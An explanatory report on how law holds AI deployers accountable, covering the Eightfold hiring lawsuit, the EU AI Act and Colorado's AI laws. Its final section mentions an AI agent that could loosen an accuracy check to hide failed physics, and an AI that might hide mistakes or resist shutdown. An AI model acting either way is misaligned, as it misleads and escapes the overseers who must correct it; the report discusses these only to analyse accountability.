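# Holding AI deployers to the law, and how oversight affects public trust in AI

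## What deployers, accountability and public trust are

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or shape decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or whose benefit claim to investigate. When they do, they must obey the law, including decades-old laws on discrimination, credit reports and personal data, and new laws that explicitly name AI. Regulators, auditors, courts and legislatures are responsible for enforcing these laws, and their work may also affect public trust. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) attribute public distrust of AI to the weakness of this system of rules and enforcement, and give little weight to people's inability to understand how AI works.

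### The Eightfold case

In July 2025, Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied through Microsoft's website for a job on "Responsible AI". She received an automated rejection two days later. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal that December and got no interview. In January 2026, the two women sued Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose software ranks applicants for both employers.

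Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, describe how Eightfold's software ranks job applicants. It compares the job description with the applicant's résumé and calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the applicant's resemblance to people who already do the job well. It then combines these into a prediction, based on what it has learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The employer sees a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also gathers data from outside the application, including social media profiles and location, and that nobody told them a report on them existed or gave them a chance to correct it. Their legal theory treats a hiring score like a credit score. A rating agency that marks someone down has to account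 to that person for the score (Fortune, 2026). Kistler said in HR Brew (2026) that "it feels like an unseen force is stopping me from being fairly considered."

These are allegations. The plaintiffs plead even the scoring "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts a client cannot yet prove, and they do not know what scores they got or whether a low score cost them an interview. Eightfold's involvement was not completely hidden from them. Bhaumik had to sign in through an account that linked to an Eightfold site, and the company's name appeared in the web address of Kistler's PayPal applications, although a name in a web address does not tell an applicant that software will score her. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software for employers' internal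 use and is not a consumer reporting agency, the kind of business that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates. The case was still at the pleading stage in federal court at the end of that month, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in its own activity, as Microsoft and PayPal do here. Eightfold is the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name (usually called a "developer" in US state laws). Bhaumik and Kistler are subjects, the people affected by the system's output. A subject may not know that the system exists.

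The court and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, are both oversight bodies, meaning that they check deployers from outside. FindLaw reports that the Bureau issued guidance in 2024 on how the 1970 Act could cover algorithmic hiring scores, then withdrew it in May 2025. The Act itself had not changed. Human oversight happens inside the deployer, for example when a recruiter at Microsoft reads the scores and can overrule them. The plaintiffs allege that employers often discard low-ranked applications before any such person looks at them.

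### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed this narrow definition because people use "accountability" for almost anything good in an organisation.

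Describing any case of accountability therefore means saying who answers to whom, for what, by what standard and with what possible consequences. In the Californian suit, Eightfold answers to a court for producing reports on applicants without giving them notice or a right to correct errors. The standard is the 1970 Act and two Californian statutes, and the possible consequences are damages and an order to change the practice.

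Bovens treated the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it an organisation is only providing information. But the consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. In many countries, an ombudsman cannot fine anyone but still gets people redress because a parliament or the press backs the findings.

The forum is also often hard to identify, since most organisations face several. Bovens listed five kinds: political forums such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups. Each applies its own criteria, so an actor can satisfy one and fail another. His list was written with European public bodies in mind and needs some adjusting for a private employer. No voter delegated power to PayPal's recruiters, so political accountability is weak, and courts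 and regulators have a larger role. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts judge by detailed standards that already exist.

He also described the reverse difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders often cannot tell who inside an organisation contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation to account, start with the person at the top, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts and administrative bodies often choose the organisation, which spares them from proving which official did what. All of these strategies assume a single organisation, but an AI hiring decision involves at least two, the provider and the deployer.

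Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, objects that the definition's language of actors and forums renames old ideas and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on an actor's freedom. The objection has some force for political theory, but the definition is still useful for deployers because it requires every part to be present, so one can check an arrangement for each part and find what is missing.

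It also distinguishes accountability from related concepts, including responsibility and liability. Bovens noted that French, German and Japanese have no separate word for accountability. Responsibility is a duty to act well, or a person's share in causing an outcome, and it can exist even when nobody asks questions. For example, a recruiter may feel responsible for a bad rejection that no one ever reviews. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties. A company that settles a claim without admitting anything has dealt with its liability but may not have explained its conduct to anyone.

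Transparency is the related concept that people most often mistake for accountability. An Eightfold engineer has published an account of how the match score works, and the plaintiffs quote it at length. This transparency helped them write their complaint, but before they sued, the publication alone did not oblige anyone to question or judge the method. Bovens similarly distinguished statutes, as a means of control, from accountability, which begins only when someone has to answer to a forum for conduct under them.

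### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, expecting it to behave acceptably. Knowles and Richards summarise the most influential model of trust within organisations, in which a person judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts.

A party is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people actually trust it. Applicants may fear an employer's software even though it was carefully tested, or never think to question a bad system that another employer runs.

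Reliance involves less than either. Kistler sent her applications through Eightfold's software because PayPal's website led there, and she alleges that she could not opt out without hurting her chances. She relied on the system to get her application to a recruiter, but that does not show whether she trusted it. Figures on how many people use AI, or submit to it, are therefore poor evidence of public trust.

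Much of the research does not separate these ideas. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, adopts a definition of trust as people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and share tasks with it. This definition suits a doctor deciding whether to follow a diagnostic tool, but it fits Kistler's case badly because the software offered her no suggestion and she had no practical way to refuse it.

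### Who trusts what, and why

The fullest attempt to sort out these meanings is *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), in which Knowles, Richards and Kroeger present an ontology, a structured list of categories. They began by reading 78 texts that a working group of 30 academics and industry professionals had assembled for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. They found that people writing about "trust in AI" gave different answers to five questions, and they sorted the answers to each question into three categories.

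| Question | Answers in the literature |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | A user, a subject or a controller |
| In what? | The technology, an organisation or structures |
| On what basis? | Cognitive (understanding the system), social (judging the people behind it) or affective (feeling safe, or betrayed) |
| With what aim? | To gain trust, to maintain it or to restore it |
| Why does trust matter? | Epistemic reasons (people rely on AI when it is right), instrumental ones (people adopt it or share data) or intrinsic ones (trust is good in itself) |

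Five questions with three possible answers each give 243 combinations, so two studies of "trust in AI" may measure things that have little in common.

The three types of truster matter most for deployers. Users knowingly work with an AI system to get something done, as a recruiter does with match scores. They use it repeatedly and can adjust their trust as they see it succeed and fail. Subjects usually have no such experience and may learn of the system only when it does harm. Knowles and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to speak of subjects trusting the technology, because subjects cannot gauge how well it works. They were surprised that 10 of the 23 papers on fairness in their second sample, drawn from a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, dealt with trust in technology.

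A controller assures the trustworthiness of the system by applying formal criteria to it. This category is awkwardly wide. It takes in those who develop AI, those who buy it, those who monitor it and those who regulate it, so Eightfold, Microsoft and the federal regulator would all be controllers. The authors acknowledge that these parties can have quite different agendas. For a study of accountability the category has to come apart again, because it puts the actor and the forum under one name. (European data protection law also uses "controller", in a different sense, for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.)

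One of the things people can trust is "structures", meaning the laws, sanctions and institutions that surround AI. Knowles and colleagues call this "deterrence-based trust", a term they take from a 1998 review of management research by Denise Rousseau and colleagues. It means trust that laws and sanctions are enough to ensure that AI is trustworthy. An applicant with this kind of trust need not understand the match score or think well of Eightfold. She believes that companies which mistreat applicants tend to get caught and punished, and that companies know this and behave accordingly. Bovens described the same mechanism from the organisation's side, noting that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand.

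Deterrence-based trust is one form of institutional trust. Institutional trust is confidence that rules and the bodies enforcing them keep a whole field of activity acceptable. Knowles and Richards warn against confusing institutional trust with trust in the organisations that make or use AI. A worker can think her employer capable of cheating her and still feel safe because she trusts the labour inspectorate.

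Knowles and colleagues picked out three common lines of argument from the 243 combinations. The first is that transparency helps users make better decisions. The second is that visible attention to fairness persuades the people affected by an organisation's AI to embrace it. The third is that accountability mechanisms protect people from harm and so let them feel safe in a society full of AI.

Accountability is the least developed of these topics. In the conference sample of 57 papers, the group on accountability was the smallest, and it contained surprisingly little about structures or regulators. Afroogh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the papers they reviewed, with 53 on trust and explainability, transparency or interpretability, and 5 on trust and accountability.

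The ontology maps what researchers have written. The paper defends it as useful but does not say with certainty that it is true. The ontology cannot show how applicants like Kistler actually come to trust or distrust.

### "Macroscopic societal accountability"

The claim that structures matter more than explanations can be traced to a single passage of the 2022 paper. Knowles and colleagues write there that public anxiety about AI goes with a perception that those who deploy it operate without restraint. The strength of oversight therefore matters, as does whether anyone can hold AI to the controls that legislatures place on it.

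They cite two earlier works for the point about legislatures. *Intelligibility and accountability* (2001), by Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, is an article on context-aware systems, computers that adjust their behaviour to a person's surroundings. *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* (2016) is a report that Guruduth Banavar wrote for IBM. They then put the phrase "macroscopic societal accountability" in quotation marks and cite *Trends and trajectories for explainable, accountable and intelligible systems* (2018), a research agenda for human–computer interaction by Ashraf Abdul and colleagues. They write that building trust in broader social systems satisfies this kind of accountability, while well-crafted explanations of single AI systems do not.

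"Macroscopic" refers to scale. Microsoft could explain one rejection to Bhaumik without showing whether anyone holds employers in general accountable for using such software. The passage is weak evidence because Knowles and colleagues use all three works to support a conceptual point and report no measurement of public trust from any of them. Their wording also treats AI as the party accountable to legislatures, which cannot be right under Bovens's definition. Software has no conduct to justify to a court and no money to lose, so the accountable actor has to be a deployer or a provider.

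### From legal duty to public trust

In a passage that appears in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the political scientist Johan Olsen (2015) breaks accountability into tasks: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and building and using the capacity to sanction. For AI deployers, these tasks form a chain that runs from duty through attribution, detection and sanction to public trust.

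A law has to impose a duty, which is disputed in the Eightfold case because the company denies that the 1970 Act covers it. Someone has to attribute the breach to an actor. Kistler and Bhaumik sued the provider but not Microsoft or PayPal, although the employers made the hiring decisions. Someone has to detect the breach, which is hard for applicants who are not told that a score exists. And an oversight body has to be able to impose a sanction that a company wants to avoid.

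Even where all of this works, public trust does not follow automatically. Deterrence-based trust is the belief that deployers have legal duties and that breaches will be detected, traced to them and punished. People can hold that belief where enforcement is weak, or lack it where enforcement is sound.

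## What the law requires of those who deploy AI

An employer that ranks applicants with software like Eightfold's has to obey several laws at once. Some ban a practice outright. Others govern outcomes, chiefly through the duty not to discriminate. A third group regulates process by requiring the deployer to assess a system, monitor it or keep its logs. The rest require disclosure to the people affected or to the public.

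The evidence an outsider needs to show a violation depends on the kind of duty. For a ban, it is enough to establish that the practice took place. Since February 2025, for example, the European Union (EU) has banned most software that infers workers' emotions, so an inspector who finds banned software running in a call centre does not have to measure any harm. Checking a duty about outcomes requires comparing how often different groups, such as men and women or older and younger applicants, pass the screening. A rejected applicant cannot make this comparison because she knows only her own result, but someone with figures for each group can make it without access to the software.

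Deployers hold the records that show whether they followed the required process. A regulator with the power to demand these records can see whether and when an employer carried out an assessment, but a system can be biased even if its records are complete. Disclosure is the easiest duty for people subject to the system to check, because anyone can look for a public notice, but they cannot tell from the notice whether it is accurate.

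### Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices in Article 5 and applies most of its detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Providers have heavier duties than deployers, whose duties are listed in Article 26.

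The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, has twelve paragraphs. The first two require a deployer to take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use, and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's other legal duties and its freedom to organise its own resources. Under paragraph 4, a deployer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

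Paragraph 5, the most demanding, requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act). It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

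Paragraph 6 requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. An employer whose hiring tool runs on the provider's servers may control very few of them.

Paragraph 7 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Paragraph 11 requires deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to it. This second duty would cover an applicant in Bhaumik's position, but it would not entitle her to the score or the reasons for it. Article 86 of the Act contains a separate right to explanation.

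The remaining paragraphs mostly concern public authorities. They may not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database of such systems (paragraph 8). Police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed (paragraph 10). They must also document each use and report annually. Deployers must use the provider's information in any impact assessment that data protection law requires (paragraph 9) and cooperate with regulators (paragraph 12).

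Almost all of Article 26 concerns process and disclosure. Equality law, not Article 26, requires the results to be free of discrimination, so a deployer could follow all twelve of the article's paragraphs and still discriminate unlawfully.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, describes the assessment as a duty of bodies governed by public law. The article also covers private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is therefore exempt, even though AI hiring tools are high-risk.

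A deployer covered by Article 27 must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes the process in which the system will be used, how long and how often, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary in the EU database, most of which is open to the public, so outsiders can see more about a city's benefits system than about a bank's credit model.

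### The delay of July 2026

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have raised the cost of compliance.

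For high-risk systems already on the market or in service by the relevant new date, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, extend this exemption to a whole "type and model". A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design afterwards without new obligations. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

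The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which already applied and had required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 27 remains, with less paperwork, because deployers may reuse parts of a data protection assessment and will get a template questionnaire from the EU's AI Office.

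Other changes made the law stricter. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists ten banned practices, up from eight. The two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that generates sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A deployer breaks these bans only if it uses a system for either purpose.

Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. They require deployers to label deepfakes, for example, but do not cover a score that only a recruiter sees.

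Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. Under strict conditions, deployers may now use data such as applicants' ethnicity to check a system's results for discrimination. The new Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to do so.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions. It repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. The 2024 Act, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. The attorney general could also have demanded the assessments.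 After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to give the person a statement of the main reasons.

The law firm Davis Polk lists the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the detailed consumer disclosures among the parts that the new law omits. What survives is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, and has four main duties for deployers:

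- **Notice.** The deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. A prominent public posting near the point of interaction is enough.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data used.
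- **Records.** It must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision.
- **Correction and human review.** On request, it must tell the person how to correct wrong personal data. It must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The last duty is worded more weakly than in the 2024 Act, which made human review depend mainly on technical feasibility. However, SB 26-189 defines the review quite strictly. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The right to correct data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so an applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not the match score that the software calculated from it.

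The duties apply only where the technology "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. A tool that only summarises applications for a recruiter is exempt. The deployer is the first to judge whether a tool meets this threshold, and applicants usually don't see that judgement being made. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, reports that draft rules published in August set detailed standards for this judgement, as well as for the explanations and human review.

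Holland & Knight (2026) note that the new Act has special provisions for health-care bodies, insurers, lenders and schools. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and he or she must generally give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Knowing or repeat violators do not get this grace period, and the provision expires in 2030.

### The court challenge and federal pre-emption

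Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act compelled speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Its complaint, as summarised by Barnes & Thornburg, alleged that Colorado was both compelling and authorising discrimination by race, sex and religion. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity.

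A magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Act in late April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the order bars penalties and investigations for violations until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The judge anticipated that Colorado might replace the Act. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI was to file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of the state adopting new legislation or rules.

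It is uncertain how far the pause in enforcement protects anyone from the replacement Act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended, but the suspension came from the challenge to the earlier Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it. Davis Polk makes the date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the signed text contains no such condition. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) scheduled the formal hearing on those rules for 26 October. Deployers should therefore plan for January, although it is uncertain how soon the state could punish a breach.

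The narrower law is also harder to challenge in court, because it no longer includes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the target of the equal protection claim and much of the vagueness claim. Challengers could still argue that the required notices and explanations are compelled speech.

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, would settle the matter more completely, but it has not happened. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a federal proposal singled out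 Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state had already repealed.

Meanwhile, states and cities continue to regulate deployers. Since October, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply instead to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An employer that only uses a hiring tool has no duties under these laws.

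### Older laws that already apply

Deployers are still regulated despite these delays and repeals. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, including an employer screening applicants. Such an organisation must have a lawful basis for the processing, tell people what it does with their data, give them access to it and correct errors. If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment.

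Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision, if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a match score, so an employer cannot safely assume that having a recruiter confirm the result takes the system outside Article 22. The Omnibus leaves these GDPR rights in place.

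Discrimination law applies whatever tool the employer uses. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both intentional discrimination and neutral-looking criteria that disproportionately exclude a protected group without being job-related. Separate federal laws cover age and disability discrimination. SB 26-189 expressly provides that neither using automated technology nor complying with SB 26-189 is a defence under discrimination or consumer law.

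Consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, such as telling customers that a person reviews every decision when nobody does. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the basis of the Eightfold suit, binds employers as well as the companies that compile reports. If a match score counts as a consumer report, an employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain it and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

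### One hiring tool in Berlin and Denver

Suppose a private company recruits for the same job in Berlin and Denver, using one tool that scores applications from 0 to 5 and shows recruiters the highest scores first. The table gives the company's main duties in each city, assuming that the AI Act covers this version of the tool from December 2027 and that the Colorado law starts on time.

| Duty | Berlin, December 2026 | Berlin, from 2 December 2027 | Denver, December 2026 | Denver, from 1 January 2027 |
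|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices | No inferring emotions from video interviews | Same | No equivalent ban | Same |
| Do not discriminate | German and EU equality law | Same | Federal and Colorado discrimination law | Same |
| Assess the system first | Data protection assessment if the risk is high | Same, using the provider's information | No general duty | No general duty |
| Monitor and keep records | General data protection records | Monitoring, suspension if a risk appears, logs for six months | General employment records | Three years of compliance records |
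| Tell applicants | How the company uses their data | Also that a high-risk AI system is involved | No general AI notice | Notice before use |
| Involve a person | Limits on solely automated decisions | Also trained staff with authority to oversee the tool | No general duty | Review on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Correct errors | Right to correct personal data | Same | Only if the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the score | Right to correct facts, but not the score |

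For eleven months of 2027, a job applicant in Denver will have a right to an AI-specific notice that the AI Act will not yet give an applicant in Berlin. The Berlin applicant will have broader rights over her data throughout, and she may also benefit from collective protection, since German works councils have a say in an employer's selection guidelines. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to keep or introduce rules like this that are more favourable to workers.

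The assumption about Berlin may well be wrong. If the provider first sold the tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design, the third column never applies to this employer. Providers often update such software, so much will depend on whether, for example, retraining the scoring model on new applications counts as a significant design change. If the deployer were a public university instead, it would have to comply by August 2030 at the latest, and would also have to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

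### The case for narrower laws, and against

Supporters of the delay can point out that a company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement when the standards explaining how to meet it do not exist and its regulator has not been set up. The European Union also maintains that the changes do not reduce protection.

That argument works better for providers than for deployers. Providers need standards for testing accuracy or documenting training data, but an employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a scoring tool, or to authorize a trained recruiter to overrule the tool. Some of Article 26 does depend on instructions that providers are not yet obliged to write, but the notice required by paragraph 11 could have started in August 2026. The delay plainly reduces protection for anyone whom a high-risk system rejects in the meantime. It also gives providers sixteen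 more months to sell systems that may then stay exempt.

The case for narrowing the law is stronger in Colorado. Discrimination was already illegal, and a separate duty of "reasonable care" left companies guessing how much testing was enough. A missing notice is also much easier to prove than a careless assessment. Narrowing a law may also protect people better if a court would otherwise block it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the replacement drew support from both parties. Its lead sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 Act.

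The main objection to SB 26-189 is that it makes evidence of discrimination harder to get. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law, but she has to find out that a group she belongs to fares worse. The impact assessments would have required employers to look for such patterns, and the 90-day rule would have required them to report what they found. The bill keeps the liability but drops both duties. The applicant gets the tool's name and a description of its role, which helps her ask questions but does not show her how other applicants fared.

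The law gives her no new right to sue over a missing notice either, so she depends on the attorney general. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

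## Who answers when an AI system breaks the law

Anyone enforcing these duties has to name a defendant. If a bank employee refuses a loan for an illegal reason, the bank is legally responsible, and sometimes the employee is too. If software produced the refusal, the possible defendants are the companies that built it, the bank that used it, the person who was supposed to check the result and, according to some lawyers, the software itself.

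### Obeying the law and answering for it

Nobody can sue an AI system under current law. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* summarises a draft analysis by an expert legal group. The analysis starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot be responsible for harm. AI cannot be held accountable under Bovens's definition of accountability either, because a court has no consequence to impose on a program.

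Developers may still be able to build systems that obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, which they define as systems that do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. Developers would have to design these agents to refuse illegal actions, even when instructed to take them. The proposal focuses on core areas such as criminal and constitutional law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest where agents replace government officials.

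The alternative they fear is an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its user. Making the user liable would restrain a henchman only partly, because the agent would still commit violations that nobody was likely to detect or trace.

Their proposal would make an AI agent a "legal actor", an entity that has legal duties even if it has no rights. They compare the agent to a knife. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. Giving agents legal duties would also help extend to AI the rule that employers are automatically liable for their employees' wrongs. That rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, so extending it requires some way to classify the agent's behaviour as wrongful.

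One objection is that many laws depend on intention, which software may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from their behaviour and could do the same for an agent that plans towards a goal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the harder problem that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. An agent could therefore obey every existing law and still do damage that no legislature foresaw.

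Law-following design solves only part of the problem for employers and lenders. An agent can refuse an order to reject everyone over 50, but a scoring model that has learned from past hiring to rank older applicants lower never receives such an order. The design also leaves open who pays when an agent breaks the law anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want to excuse developers or users. They favour fines and damages in many settings, and in some high-stakes ones they would require deployers to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

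### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, place the duty on people. They worry that a company could escape laws that depend on intention by having software perform the act. They propose using two techniques that courts already apply to people and companies. A court can presume that an actor intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the conduct was reasonable.

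The person or organisation behind the software is liable, whether for using it to act on their behalf, failing to train or supervise it properly, or hosting it for others despite a foreseeable risk. Ayres and Balkin add that no deployer should owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a person with an AI system. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would owe the same standard when software gives the advice.

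Ayres and Balkin consider a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. American law protects people who criticise public figures unless they knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, but it makes no sense to ask what a chatbot knew. Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings.

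The best reply is that rules about intention protect human freedom, and that people still build and use the software. Ayres and Balkin answer that fear of a lawsuit does not stop a program from producing output, and they keep the ordinary rules for a person who publishes that output. Their answer is less convincing for the company that builds the chatbot, which may protect itself by blocking true statements along with false ones. The disagreement matters less in hiring, because Title VII does not always require a claimant to prove intent.

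### The case for legal personhood

A legislature could instead make the AI system a legal person, so people could sue it as they sue a company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can confer to solve practical problems, including accountability. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised the option in a 2025 discussion paper. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Commission warned of "liability gaps" in which no person is liable for what an AI system does, but thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change.

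Legal personhood makes the most sense for an agent that keeps running when nobody can identify its owner. If the law required every such agent to hold money or insurance, its victims could claim compensation from that.

Critics reply that this gets the history of legal persons wrong. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An autonomous agent may have no such officeholder. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that AI personhood could help people evade liability, and favors tracing fault through the system to the people whose choices it carries out. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay similarly conclude that attributing an AI system's conduct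 to people serves the same practical purpose as personhood would.

The critics have the better argument for hiring and lending, where there is always a deployer. According to Legal Futures, a legal news site, the Law Commission said a possible advantage of legal personality for AI is that it could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. But a rejected loan applicant would be worse off, because her claim would be against a program with only the assets its owner had chosen to give it, instead of against the bank.

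### Accountability asymmetry

Even if the right company always pays, the threat of payment may not deter the AI system that makes the decision. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the program to finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide that the physics was wrong. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage her career, but the agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

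One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either. The law regulates the manufacturer and the airline, which gives them good reason to make the autopilot safe. DeBardeleben accepts much of this and does not want to blame the model, but he distinguishes "who pays after failure" from what stops a bad action before it happens. Liability has to lead to controls, such as narrow permissions, complete logs and a separate check on important actions.

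He also considers giving AI systems a stake in their own future, so that penalties could deter them. He thinks this could backfire, because a system that wanted to keep its authority might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

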